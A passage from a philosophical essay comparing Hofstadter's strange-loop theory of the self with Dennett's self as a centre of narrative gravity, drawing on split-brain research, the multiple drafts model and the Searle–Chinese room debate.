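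Hofstadter's account also differs from Gödel's proof in relying on an inability to see the lower level. G would still refer to itself if everyone could see both of its readings, the one about numbers and the one about formulas. Hofstadter tries to make the two cases match with a fable about a people who read the formulas of *Principia Mathematica* as messages that say whether they are safe to eat, and who cannot conceive that the formulas might also be about numbers. Russell saw only the lower reading of his formulas, while the people in the fable, like human beings looking at themselves, see only the higher one. The fable describes the inability well, but it doesn't show that a self requires it. A being that could watch its own neurons might represent itself as fully as Ruth does and find nothing paradoxical in doing so. It seems better to say that the ability to represent oneself makes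 a self possible, and that the inability to see the lower level explains why the self seems to be the ultimate source of its actions.

The ability also suggests why Hofstadter places the tangled hierarchy among symbols rather than neurons. Neurons form circles in which each cell excites the next, but no neuron in such a circle is about the next one or ranks above it, so there is no hierarchy to tangle. Symbols, however, can be about other symbols. In a passage that Nenu quotes, Hofstadter writes that the brain's subsystem for the self keeps track of which symbols are active, and must therefore contain "symbols for symbols, and symbols for the actions of symbols". When Ruth notices that she keeps thinking about Paul, her self-symbol is a level above her symbol for Paul. When she notices that she is watching herself, her self-symbol also represents itself, and no symbol is clearly at the top.

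Representation closes the loop in the brain. If a brain contains a symbol for the creature that also covers the creature's own symbols, then the loop is real in the way that Gödel's is, regardless of which level causes what. The neurons beneath the loop are an inviolate level because no thought can change the laws of chemistry by which they fire, although thinking can change the connections between them, as when a person learns a telephone number.

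### A mirage that people cannot do without

Hofstadter also calls the self an illusion. He reports that at sixteen or seventeen he came to see consciousness as a mirage, though a peculiar one that perceived itself. Closer to Truth's *Hofstadter's Strange Loops* quotes his later description of people as "self-perceiving, self-inventing, locked-in mirages". This view is hard to reconcile with his relief that some strange loops are real.

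Hofstadter illustrates this with a story about some envelopes. He once reached into a small box, squeezed the hundred or so envelopes inside, and felt what seemed to be a marble in the middle. He would confidently have said that it was round and about half an inch across, but when he took out the envelopes, he found no marble. Each envelope has a point where three layers of paper and some glue overlap, and a hundred such points in a row resist the fingers much as a marble would. Both the resistance and the arrangement of paper that caused it were real.

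In this comparison, the self-symbol is real and corresponds to the arrangement of paper. The marble corresponds to what people take the "I" to be, a single solid thing that moves the body and that nothing else moves. So a person's strange loop can be real even if their idea of it is false. Hofstadter points out one difference between the two cases. He could empty the box and look between the envelopes, but nobody can do that with their own brain, so the "I" continues to seem solid.

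Hofstadter doesn't want people to give up the idea of the "I", which he calls a "surprisingly reliable and totally indispensable distortion". It distorts because it leaves out the physics. It is reliable because "Ruth promised" is a good guide to what Ruth will do, and indispensable because nobody could get through a day by keeping track of particles. He says a physicist's "I" is as firmly rooted as a novelist's.

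The sceptic in one of Hofstadter's dialogues objects that an illusion must deceive someone, and asks whom the brain deceives if there is no "I". The other speaker, whom the magazine Numéro Cinq (2010) identifies with Hofstadter, replies that the "I" is an illusion because nothing can come out of nothing, which doesn't answer the question. A better reply, suggested by the careenium, is that the system as a whole has a false description of itself. The system must contain this description and act on it, but no second observer inside has to believe it. It remains open whether a system could have such a description without someone to whom it *feels* true.

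### Consciousness as thinking

Hofstadter titles his nineteenth chapter "Consciousness = Thinking", and he means that the two are identical. Numéro Cinq notes that he uses "self", "soul", "I" and "consciousness" as synonyms, and Nenu points to an earlier essay in which he says that thinking and being conscious are the same. Hofstadter says that by thinking he means having a large enough repertoire of symbols. He must also mean using them, because a person in dreamless sleep still has all of their symbols.

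Hofstadter was more cautious in 1979. In a passage that Nenu quotes, he described awareness as "the monitoring of brain activity by a subsystem of the brain itself", and said only that this seems to resemble the sensation that people call consciousness. The 1979 and 2007 formulas may not apply to the same creatures. An animal with a large repertoire of symbols for prey, weather and landmarks, but none that keep track of its other symbols, would seem to be conscious by the 2007 formula but not by the 1979 one. Hofstadter could reply that such an animal is impossible, because any repertoire that large will come to include symbols for the animal's own thoughts.

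Hofstadter equates being conscious with having a self-concept, but neither Gödel's proof nor any experiment directly supports this. Anyone who agrees with Nagel that an animal can have experiences without any beliefs about them will reject the equation, as will anyone who agrees with Chalmers that explaining the self-concept leaves experience unexplained. But Hofstadter's account of consciousness depends on it. Without it, he has described how a brain might come to have a concept of itself, but not why having one should feel like anything.

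### Missing steps

Hofstadter doesn't explain how neurons make up a symbol. Nenu takes Hofstadter's symbols to be groups of neurons that fire together in particular patterns, and finds him deliberately vague beyond that. Closer to Truth also notes that he does not speculate about neural structures. This vagueness causes trouble when he applies the idea to a mosquito. He suspects that it escapes a hand by something like a reflex, without any symbol for danger, but he admits that this is a subjective guess. Someone who disagreed could not settle the question, because Hofstadter never says what a pattern of firing must do to count as a symbol.

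Hofstadter describes symbols as the physical counterparts of concepts, just as genes are the chemical counterparts of inherited traits. The comparison gives him some defence, since biologists reasoned successfully about genes for decades before they knew the chemistry. But those biologists had breeding experiments, in which traits appeared among the offspring in predictable proportions, and Hofstadter has no comparable results for symbols.

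The step from symbols to a self-symbol is also incomplete. Nenu objects that Hofstadter assumes the self-symbol exists, and asks why a brain that represents the world should also come to represent its own representations. He finds the idea somewhat plausible but thinks nobody can currently confirm or refute it. Hofstadter argues that a creature is always part of its own surroundings. This may explain why a dog has a symbol for its tail, which it can see and feel, but not why it would have a symbol for its own symbols, which it never sees or feels.

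Self-perception also does not follow automatically from perception. Hofstadter notes that robot cars that crossed a desert by themselves spend no time looking at themselves, because it would be useless to them. A creature would presumably develop symbols about its own symbols only if it had some use for them. The social part of his account suggests one. Paul responds to what Ruth believes, wants and promises, so she will get on better with him if she can keep track of these things too. That would explain why such symbols are worth having, but not how a brain forms them.

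## Dennett's account: the self as a centre of narrative gravity

Hofstadter looks for the self among the brain's symbols, but Dennett thinks that anyone who looks for it inside the brain has misunderstood what kind of thing a self is. Dennett starts from how people interpret one another, then uses the brain to explain why they have so much to interpret.

Dennett made the case in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*. The essay first appeared in English in 1988, when the Times Literary Supplement printed it as "Why Everyone Is a Novelist", a title he did not choose. It appeared under its present title in 1992. Alfonso Muñoz Corcuera compared the versions for his Spanish translation, *El Yo como centro de gravedad narrativa* (2013), and found few substantive differences, though the 1992 text lacks a concession about multiple personality that the others contain.

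### A point with no mass

An object's centre of gravity is the point at which it would balance. For anything of ordinary size, it is the average position of the object's parts, with heavier parts counting for more. Along a single line,

*x* = (*m*₁*x*₁ + *m*₂*x*₂ + ...) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + ...)

where each *m* is the mass of a part and the matching *x* is its position. Suppose a pitcher of water has a mass of 990 grams and its centre of gravity is at position 0. Someone sticks 10 grams of bubble gum on the handle, 10 centimetres away. The new centre is at (990 × 0 + 10 × 10) / 1,000 = 0.1 centimetres, so it has moved by a millimetre.

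Dennett uses the example of bubble gum stuck to a pitcher to show how little a centre of gravity resembles a particle. A moving particle has to pass through the places in between, but the pitcher's centre of gravity jumps, because the gum counts as part of the pitcher only once it sticks. The centre has no mass or colour, and its only physical property is its location. Dennett calls it an abstractum, a term he takes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, and "a theorist's fiction". He means no disrespect, since physicists could hardly do without it. "Because its centre of gravity is so low" is a good explanation of why a lamp doesn't tip over, and it competes with plainly causal explanations such as "because it's nailed to the table".

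Dennett then imagines a steam-powered unicycle with many moving parts. By coincidence, its centre of gravity follows exactly the path of one iron atom in the crankshaft. He says it would still be a category mistake to identify the centre of gravity with that atom. The term "category mistake" comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who supervised Dennett's doctorate. Ryle's example was a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

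Dennett thinks a neuroscientist who hopes to point to a cell in the hippocampus and say "that's the self" is making the same mistake. Selves do have rough locations. If three people are sitting on a park bench, there are three selves in a row, all about the same distance from the fountain. Brain research may narrow these locations a little, but Dennett sees no reason to expect that it could narrow them to a single cell.

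A physicist posits a centre of gravity to predict what a chair will do. An anthropologist observing human beings faces a similar but harder problem, and Dennett thinks it helps to organise the interpretation of everything a person does around one central abstraction, her self. Each person also has to interpret herself this way, which he thinks is at least as difficult as interpreting other people.

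Two physicists who measure the same pitcher will calculate the same centre of gravity, but Dennett gives no rule for getting from a person's words and actions to a self. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, tries to supply something closer to one. He proposes that a self is a simple, abstract set of psychological dispositions around which the person's actual, fluctuating dispositions are evenly distributed. A man who is saintly on some days and short-tempered on others might have a self of middling patience. On Sebo's view, people's stories about themselves are attempts to describe this centre, so they can be wrong. Dennett has a harder time saying what a mistaken autobiography would be mistaken about, because he thinks the self is a character in it.

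### What the text leaves open

Dennett explains the narrative part of his idea through characters in novels. *Moby Dick* opens with the words "Call me Ishmael", where "me" refers to the character, not to Herman Melville. Readers learn a great deal about Ishmael, including much that Melville never wrote down, because they fill in what any reasonable person would assume. Arthur Conan Doyle never says how many nostrils Sherlock Holmes has, but the answer is two. Neither the text nor any reasonable assumption settles whether Holmes has a mole on his left shoulder blade, and Dennett says there is no fact of the matter. Aristotle, by contrast, either had such a mole or didn't, even if nobody will ever find out.

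Atoms and neutrinos are like Aristotle in this respect. Scientists infer that they exist and then discover things about them that the original theory left out. Reichenbach called such inferred entities illata, to distinguish them from abstracta. Centres of gravity are abstracta. Like Holmes, they have only the properties that a theory gives them, so anyone who wonders whether they might really be neutrinos has misunderstood the theory.

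Dennett's comparisons of the self to a centre of gravity and to Sherlock Holmes nevertheless imply different views of what determines a self. The pitcher's centre of gravity would be where it is even if nobody had ever thought about it, whereas Holmes depends entirely on what Doyle wrote and how people read it. The first comparison suggests that facts about the person determine the self, while the second suggests that the story told about the person does. Dennett seems to want both to play a part.

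Dennett uses another example to explain the role of storytelling. John Updike had written three novels about a former basketball player called Rabbit Angstrom. Dennett imagines readers asking Updike for a novel about Rabbit's youth, to answer questions that the first novel left open. Updike would have to invent the answers rather than reveal secrets or do research, and they would make Rabbit a more definite character. Dennett thinks people do this to themselves all the time. Suppose that Ruth, who phoned Paul in the earlier example, asks herself at forty whether she really wanted to be a doctor when she was nineteen. She can't change whether she applied to medical school. But perhaps nothing about her at nineteen settled whether she wanted to be a doctor or only liked the idea, and the answer she gives at forty will make her a more definite person from then on.

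Dennett says this would be magical if the self were anything but an abstractum, which seems too strong. There is no exact boundary between a hill and a valley until surveyors draw one, but hills are not fictions. Ruth's case could be similar. "Really wanted" may just be vague, and the indeterminacy of her past is compatible with several views about what she is.

### Gilbert

Melville was a real person, but Dennett argues that a fictional self does not need a real self to invent it. If it did, his account would be circular. He imagines a computer that writes novels. Its designers have given it plenty of information and some partly random ways of starting a story, but they don't know what it will write. When they switch it on, it prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by what reads like Gilbert's autobiography. Dennett stipulates that the machine is not conscious, so Gilbert is a fictional self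 whose author is not a self. In the 1980s Dennett expected some of his audience to find such a machine hard to believe, but programs now write passable fiction.

He then puts the computer on wheels and gives it a television camera. It still tells Gilbert's story, but now the story matches what happens to the robot. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon tells of somebody who looks like you hitting Gilbert with a bat. When the robot gets stuck in a closet, it calls out "Help me!", and after you let it out, it sends a note that reads "Thank you. Love, Gilbert." Is Gilbert the robot, or a character that the robot has made up? Dennett says that the computer knows nothing about the world and doesn't know that it is creating a character, and that the same is true of a human brain.

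This answers the objection about authorship, because it shows that a process containing no self can produce a coherent, even largely true, story with a self at its centre. But the example doesn't show that human beings are selves only in the way that Gilbert is. Someone who thinks a real self must be conscious will object that Dennett left consciousness out by stipulation, and Dennett would need his theory of consciousness to reply. The computer would also need some running record of where the robot is and what has happened to it. Dennett doesn't describe such a record, but Hofstadter tries to with his self-symbol.

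Dennett calls the robot a "self-interpreter". Muñoz Corcuera points out that the English term can mean either something that interprets itself or a self that does the interpreting. Dennett's argument works only with the first meaning, because the second would bring back the author he has just removed from his account.

### How people began to talk to themselves

If nobody inside the brain is writing the story, we need another explanation of why brains produce one. Dennett's answer relies on the American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who held that a normal mind is a loose collection of partly independent systems. These systems don't all have direct access to one another's information, so they get it indirectly.

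To explain how speech became one of those means, Dennett adapts an idea from the psychologist Julian Jaynes, author of *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976). In Dennett's version, our ancestors could speak before they were really conscious, and they blurted things out much as bees dance. They fell into the habit of asking for help when they were stuck, and of answering when others asked. One day somebody asked a question when nobody else was around, and hearing it prompted him to answer it himself. One part of his brain had the problem and another part had the solution, but they were poorly connected inside his head, so the sound of his voice carried the question from one to the other.

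The habit of talking to oneself was useful, so it spread, perhaps by imitation alone. But speaking aloud was slow and let others overhear secrets, so people later began to mutter, and eventually to speak silently. Dennett thinks that much of conscious thinking is this silent speech. He finds support in Ryle's posthumous *On Thinking* (1979), which asks what Rodin's statue *The Thinker* is doing. Ryle suggested that a person who is thinking is teaching himself something. This makes sense if different parts of the mind know different things, because the teacher then knows something the pupil doesn't.

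Dennett calls his story speculative. In a footnote in the 1992 version, he also warns against assuming that helpful answers to other people's questions would have aided survival, or that the practice would have lasted if it had arisen. A spoken question can pass information from one part of the brain to another only if the second part understands speech, a further condition that he doesn't discuss. Some parts may understand speech and others may not, and patients whose hemispheres have lost their main connection provide some evidence about this.

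### The pencil in the bag

The corpus callosum is a band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Patients recover so well that Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at Caltech, wondered what the band was for. *A little history goes a long way* describes how he investigated this in cats and monkeys before he, Gazzaniga and others turned to human patients.

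In the experiments Dennett reports, a patient reaches into a closed bag with her left hand, feels an object and tries to name it. Touch signals from the left hand go to the right hemisphere, but in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. With the callosum cut, the information about the object doesn't reach the hemisphere that controls speech.

Some patients found a way round this. Pain signals, unlike ordinary touch signals, reach both hemispheres. If the object was a pencil, the patient might press its point hard into her left palm. Her left hemisphere then registered that the object was sharp, and she began to guess aloud. As her guesses improved, her right hemisphere made her smile. She could tell from the smile that she was getting closer, and she soon gave the correct answer. Muñoz Corcuera traces the example to a chapter that Gazzaniga published in 1978. Later evidence supports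 the claim about pain. In *Split-Brain*, De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) cite brain scans of patients without a callosum in which painful stimulation of one hand activated both hemispheres.

Dennett suggests that patients may have learned the trick because of the operation, or that the operation may have revealed something everyone's brain does all the time. He follows Gazzaniga in preferring the second explanation. On that view, the patient with the pencil is doing much the same thing as the ancestor who answered his own question.

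Gazzaniga also found that patients explain actions whose causes they don't know. In his best-known example, a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a picture of a snowy scene. His left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The patient wasn't lying, and he had no sense of guessing. Gazzaniga attributed such explanations to an "Interpreter" in the left hemisphere. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* describes this Interpreter as depending on inference as well as language. Dennett concludes that all of us are "virtuoso novelists" who try to make our behaviour cohere into a single good story, and that the self is the "chief fictional character" of that story.

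### What later studies of split-brain patients found

In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. The patients could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and they did far better than chance at indicating where and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even on trials where they felt confident. Many textbooks had reported that a split-brain patient can respond to a picture on the left only with the left hand, and to a picture on the right only with the right hand or in words. Like earlier patients, however, the two could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

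Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres might be cueing each other. A tiny movement of the eyes or face, started by one hemisphere, can signal to the other which of a few possible pictures has appeared, as in a subtler form of the pencil trick. According to Discover, Pinto and colleagues themselves raised another possibility. Both patients had had their operations decades earlier, so their brains may have found new ways to exchange information.

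In a later joint review, de Haan and colleagues, who come from both sides of this dispute, agree that perception is largely split but control of action often is not. They consider cueing, connections below the cortex that surgeons leave intact, and each hemisphere's partial control of the arm on its own side. They could not settle whether these patients have one stream of consciousness or two. They also describe a patient, Joe, who played a version of "20 questions" with himself. An experimenter flashed a digit to his right hemisphere, and Joe guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. This looks like two people cooperating, but they allow that Joe may have known the digit all along and only had trouble finding the word.

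*Visual integration across fixation* (2023) adds another patient, DDC. He was very poor at matching two pictures on opposite sides of the point he was looking at, but was confident he was doing well. When the task forced him to work deliberately, step by step, he could combine the information.

Results from more recent patients are closer to the textbook account. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) studied four people in Germany between six months and about seven years after surgery. Three had no callosum left. The fourth, BT, kept about a centimetre at the back. The blindfolded patients named objects by touch, much as in Gazzaniga's bag experiment. In another test, an experimenter touched one of the patient's fingers, and the patient indicated the same spot on that hand or the other.

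| Patient | Callosum | Named object in right hand | Named object in left hand | Found spot on same hand | Found spot on other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm left | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | none left | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | none left | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | none left | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

TJ's results are the clearest. She insisted she felt nothing in her left hand, so the experimenters stopped after one object. Yet she located every touch on that hand when she could answer with the same hand. She had trouble arranging coloured blocks with her right hand and said something must be wrong with her vision. She then completed five of the six patterns with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues treat her remark as a possible example of the Interpreter at work, though they call it an anecdote.

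The numbers are small, and the naming test is weaker than it looks. Bekir and colleagues set chance at one in five because there were five objects, but a patient who didn't know which five to expect would hardly ever name one correctly by luck. NR named three of the five in his left hand, which suggests that some information was crossing between the hemispheres.

The same study is relevant to Dennett's ancestor. TJ made 4 out of 12 gestures correctly with her left hand when following spoken instructions, but 9 out of 9 when copying. Her right hemisphere apparently understood little speech, so a question asked aloud would not have helped it much. NR followed spoken instructions with either hand. Talking to oneself may therefore connect some parts of some brains, but it can't be the general solution to the problem of access.

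BT behaved as if his whole callosum were intact. Brain scans by Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, are consistent with this. Activity in the two hemispheres remained coordinated in patients who had kept part of the callosum, but cutting it completely severely disrupted that coordination. Bekir and colleagues suggest that BT's brain reorganised itself in the years after surgery. If brains can do this, patients may also learn tricks like the one with the pencil after the operation, the explanation Dennett and Gazzaniga thought less likely.

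The dispute was still going on in March 2026, when Edward de Haan again argued that the evidence does not require two agents. He was speaking at a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Michael Miller reported there that some of the German patients had taken a computerised version of Pinto's test with eye tracking and showed no sign of unified control. Gazzaniga co-authored both German studies and de Haan co-authored Pinto's, so neither side is neutral about the other's work.

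### Counting centres

Dennett says that doctors sometimes have to posit "two centers of gravity, two selves" to make sense of a patient. The split-brain evidence gives this only limited support. For a few seconds in the laboratory, it can help to treat TJ as two sources of behaviour, one that feels the object and one that speaks. But outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave much like anybody else and report feeling unchanged. A second centre of narrative gravity would also need its own narrative, and nobody has shown that a right hemisphere keeps a separate life story going. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett himself doubted that the right hemisphere's brief periods of independence give it enough of a story to count as a fully developed second self.

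Dennett's account also allows for cases between one self and two. De Haan and colleagues mention the suggestion, which they attribute to Nagel among others, that a split brain might contain a non-whole number of conscious agents. That is hard to understand if an agent is a thing. But a story can cohere fairly well around one character and slightly better around two, and on Dennett's view there may then be no further fact about how many selves there are.

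Multiple personality is a better example for Dennett because each character has a biography. He discusses two famous American cases, the women known as Eve and Sybil, whose stories appeared as books in 1957 and 1973. Some psychotherapists told him that Sybil had been something like the novel-writing machine, and that an eager therapist had drawn new characters out of her. Dennett replies that this probably explains why so many personalities appear once therapy has begun, but he thinks there is good evidence that a few patients had two, three or four selves before any therapist met them. This concession is missing from the 1992 text, which leaves the sceptical explanation unanswered.

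Humphrey and Dennett (1989), in *Speaking for our selves*, examine multiple personality disorder at greater length. They open with a fairground act in Cambridge in the early 1960s, in which a naked woman stood motionless as Florence Nightingale and then, after a moment's darkness, as Joan of Arc. They compare a self to a head of state, who represents a country without controlling everything that happens in it. On their account, a person tries out several possible selves and normally settles on one as "Head of Mind". In a patient with multiple personality, different selves fill this role at different times.

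Psychiatrists now call the condition dissociative identity disorder, and some have argued that diagnostic methods reinforce its symptoms. That would be a serious problem for anyone who thought each personality existed separately before diagnosis, but it is less serious for Dennett, who believes that other people help to create everybody's self. He then needs a way to tell a patient from an actress, however. Perhaps the difference is that the woman in the tent went home afterwards to one life, in which posing as Joan of Arc was her job.

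### No inner theatre and no final draft

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett makes this account of the self part of a theory of consciousness, which he also set out with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne. In *Time and the Observer*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) argue against what they call the Cartesian Theater, the idea that everything comes together at one place in the brain and is presented there for judgment, so that a person experiences things in the order they arrive. Few scientists would say they believe in a soul that watches this presentation, but Dennett and Kinsbourne think many who have rejected the soul still assume that such a place exists.

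They offer the multiple drafts model instead. Different parts of the brain detect the colour, shape and movement of an object at different times. Once a part has detected something, no other part needs to detect it again for an inner audience. The results influence speech, memory and action, and later results can overwrite earlier ones. At any moment, many fragments of story exist at various stages of editing, and none is the official version.

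Their main evidence is an effect called colour phi. An experimenter shows a red spot for 150 milliseconds and then, after a 50-millisecond gap, a green spot a short distance away for the same time. People report seeing a single spot that moves across and changes abruptly from red to green about halfway. Yet nothing moved, and until the green spot appeared, the brain had no information about the direction of the movement or the second colour. How can they see the change before the green spot appears?

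If there is an inner theatre, there are two possible answers. One is that the person experiences a red spot and then a green one, with no movement, but her brain immediately replaces the memory with a false one. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this Orwellian, after the officials in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who rewrite old newspapers. The other is that her brain delays the experience until it has registered the green spot and inserted the movement, so she experiences only the edited version. They call this Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, where the false evidence was prepared in advance. The University of Southampton's *Dennett* gives the example of a woman without glasses who walks past you, and whom you remember as wearing them. Either you saw her correctly and your memory changed a moment later, or you hallucinated the glasses from the start.

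Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that no evidence could decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts. Both can be consistent with the same brain events at exactly the same times, and both predict that the person will sincerely say she saw the spot move. Suppose she presses a button very quickly when the red spot appears. A defender of the Orwellian account can say that she experienced the spot and forgot how it first looked, while a defender of the Stalinesque account can say that she pressed the button before she was conscious of anything. She cannot tell from her own experience which account is right. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the accounts differ only over when something enters the theatre, and that since there is no theatre, there is no fact about which account is correct.

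This last step is the most disputed. A difference might exist even if nobody can detect it. Some critics also hold that in related effects, such as metacontrast, where a ring hides a disc shown just before it, the evidence favours the Stalinesque explanation. Dennett has other reasons for rejecting the theatre that don't depend on colour phi. If experience required an inner viewer, somebody would have to explain how the viewer sees, and a second theatre inside the first wouldn't help. But those reasons count against an inner observer, and a critic could reject the observer while still holding that each experience begins at a definite time.

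In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett applies the model to himself. He had described sitting in a rocking chair one spring day and looking at a maple tree through old glass, whose flaw made the branches seem to ripple in time with a Vivaldi concerto. He wrote the description weeks or months later. He says it would have come out differently if he had spoken into a tape recorder at the time, partly because hearing his own words would have changed what he thought next. He warns against supposing that there are facts, now lost, about exactly which details were conscious at that moment. There are facts about which systems in his brain detected which details and when, but he denies that these settle which details were conscious.

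The brain does many things at once, but it produces speech one sentence at a time. To explain how, Dennett borrows the idea of a virtual machine from computing, where a program can make one kind of computer behave like another. He proposes that human consciousness works like a virtual machine that does one thing after another, running on the parallel brain. Evolution built that brain, and culture supplied most of the virtual machine through language and the habit of talking to oneself, which he had traced to the ancestor with nobody to ask.

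The self belongs to this second, acquired layer. Goodreads' *Consciousness Explained Quotes* includes a passage comparing it to a club, which lasts only because of a web of beliefs, "and when those beliefs lapse, it lapses". The comparison with Ishmael is therefore inexact, because Melville's text no longer changes. A person's self is the centre of a story with no final text, which she and others are still writing, and what she tells depends partly on who asks and when.

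## What Dennett took from Hofstadter and what he changed

Hofstadter and Dennett were friends for more than forty years, and their accounts of the self have much in common. Both men replace the soul with something that a brain produces unintentionally, and both think people misunderstand what it is. The documents show that they held a common view of the mind by 1981 and went on to praise and defend each other's work, but most of the debts that either acknowledged were Hofstadter's to Dennett. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* appeared four years before the symposium remarks that became Dennett's essay on the self, but the documents don't establish that Dennett got the idea from Hofstadter.

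### The position they shared in 1981

*The Mind's I* collects twenty-seven stories and essays, all but one followed by the editors' "reflections", signed with their initials. According to the London Review of Books, they chose pieces that throw light on self-reference, personal identity, consciousness, and the relations between language, mind and brain. In the introduction, they described an emerging view of the mind as software, "an abstract sort of thing" that doesn't depend on any particular physical body. They also called minds "self-updating" or "self-designing" systems of representations. Hofstadter's later account of the strange loop and Dennett's of the narrative self both fit that description. A strange loop is a system of representations that includes one of itself, and a narrative self is the character one finds in the words such a system produces.

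These phrases come from a hostile review by the American philosopher John Searle, published in The New York Review of Books in April 1982. The editors had reprinted Searle's attack on the software view in the book. In his review, he attributed three claims to both editors: that minds are computer programs, that the biology of the brain is irrelevant because the same program could run on other materials, and that anything able to convince a competent judge that it has a mind does have one.

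Searle took thirst as his first example. Renin from the kidneys leads to the production of angiotensin, which makes neurons in the hypothalamus fire. A computer can simulate that sequence, but it can also simulate a fire without burning anything down. Searle imagined running the thirst simulation on millions of old beer cans powered by windmills, until a can popped up with "I am thirsty" written on it. He asked whether anyone would think the apparatus was really thirsty.

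Searle then repeated his Chinese room argument. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer also has only rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that no program can give its symbols a meaning.

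Hofstadter and Dennett answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. According to Searle, Hofstadter and Dennett's only answer was that no normal person has such a memory, which is true but beside the point.

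A better reply to Searle would have been that part of a person can do something the person as a whole seems unable to do. TJ, the split-brain patient, could locate touches on a hand that she insisted was numb. If part of a person can register what she sincerely denies feeling, a memorised program might understand what the man who memorised it doesn't, though this doesn't show that it would. On Hofstadter's later theory, symbols get their meaning by staying aligned with events. This gives Searle some support, because it's doubtful that symbols stay aligned with events in a room that receives only written characters.

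Searle also complained that the reflections on his article attributed the phrase "a few slips of paper" to him and repeated it five times. He had never written it, although the phrase "bits of paper" does appear in the article. He inferred from the initials that Hofstadter, not Dennett, was to blame. But in the notes to *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter remembers Dennett as the author of those reflections, and believes Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" there for a thought experiment built to produce a particular reaction. If Hofstadter himself was unsure who wrote what, it is hard for anyone else to tell which parts of the book are whose.

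Dennett once answered Searle with a line from a 1951 song, "It ain't the meat, it's the motion." Hofstadter quotes it with approval and argues that organic chemistry can't be enough for consciousness, since kidneys and kneecaps aren't conscious. Organisation must play some part, and he asks why it couldn't play the whole part. Perhaps it could, but this argument doesn't address Searle's view. Searle had allowed that a system with a different chemistry might have a mind if it could cause what brains cause, and denied only that running a program was enough.

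### Stated debts and mere resemblances

When the philosopher William Barrett criticised Hofstadter's contributions to *The Mind's I* in the New York Times, Dennett defended Hofstadter in a letter to the paper, calling Barrett's stance "preposterous". Yet Dennett's essay on the self as a centre of narrative gravity never names Hofstadter. It credits Jaynes, Gazzaniga, Ryle and Reichenbach with the ideas Dennett adapts from them, and even credits the philosopher David Lewis with the question about Sherlock Holmes's nostrils and the biologist Humberto Maturana with the remark that a speaker may be talking to himself. Since Dennett acknowledges such small points, he would probably have mentioned Hofstadter if he had thought he was borrowing from him. We can't be certain, because a closing note says that the essay draws heavily on Dennett's other recent papers without citing them one by one.

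Dennett's warmest statement about Hofstadter came much later, in *Instead of a Review* (2007), where he discussed *I Am a Strange Loop* together with a book by the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky. He said he was "much too close, personally and intellectually" to both men to write a proper academic review. He wrote that each discipline he knew avoided taking them seriously: neuroscientists asked for data, philosophers for proofs, cognitive psychologists for models that make testable predictions, and artificial intelligence researchers for a program that runs. Dennett conceded that speculation can be a waste of time when the speculator is ill-informed or undisciplined, but he thought Hofstadter and Minsky had earned the right to speculate through years of building and dismantling computer models. He judged that both books succeeded, "at least for me".

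Overcoming Bias' *Dennett's Special Pleading*, a blog post that quotes much of this piece, asks how much weight Dennett should give a favourable impression when he admits his bias and knows that the relevant academics disagree. That is a fair question about the merits of Hofstadter's book. The admission is more useful as evidence that Hofstadter influenced Dennett, since Dennett had no need to call the closeness intellectual. But Dennett could be close to Hofstadter's theory without having taken anything from it.

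A passage in Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, reproduced in *A virtual machine made of virtual* (2025), sounds a good deal like Hofstadter. Dennett writes that human thinking depends on "a virtual machine made of virtual machines made of virtual machines". He says that explaining it from neurons alone would be as hopeless as working out what a phone's apps do by studying its circuits without looking at the screen. Users don't need to know how an app works, and in his view people are in the same position towards themselves, as "guests in our own brains". Hofstadter likewise holds that people can't see anything in their brains below the level of symbols.

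The two explanations differ, however. Dennett thinks the brain's interface exists for the benefit of other people, who need some access to what a person can do but can't follow the details. The person can then use it on herself. Hofstadter's explanation requires no audience, because a creature that perceived itself only through its symbols would be just as unable to perceive its neurons if it lived alone. The passage doesn't mention strange loops. The reference list in Dennett's *Review of Other Minds* (2019) doesn't include Hofstadter either, although the book under review, by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, is about the origins of consciousness. The list has only three works, so it is slight evidence either way.

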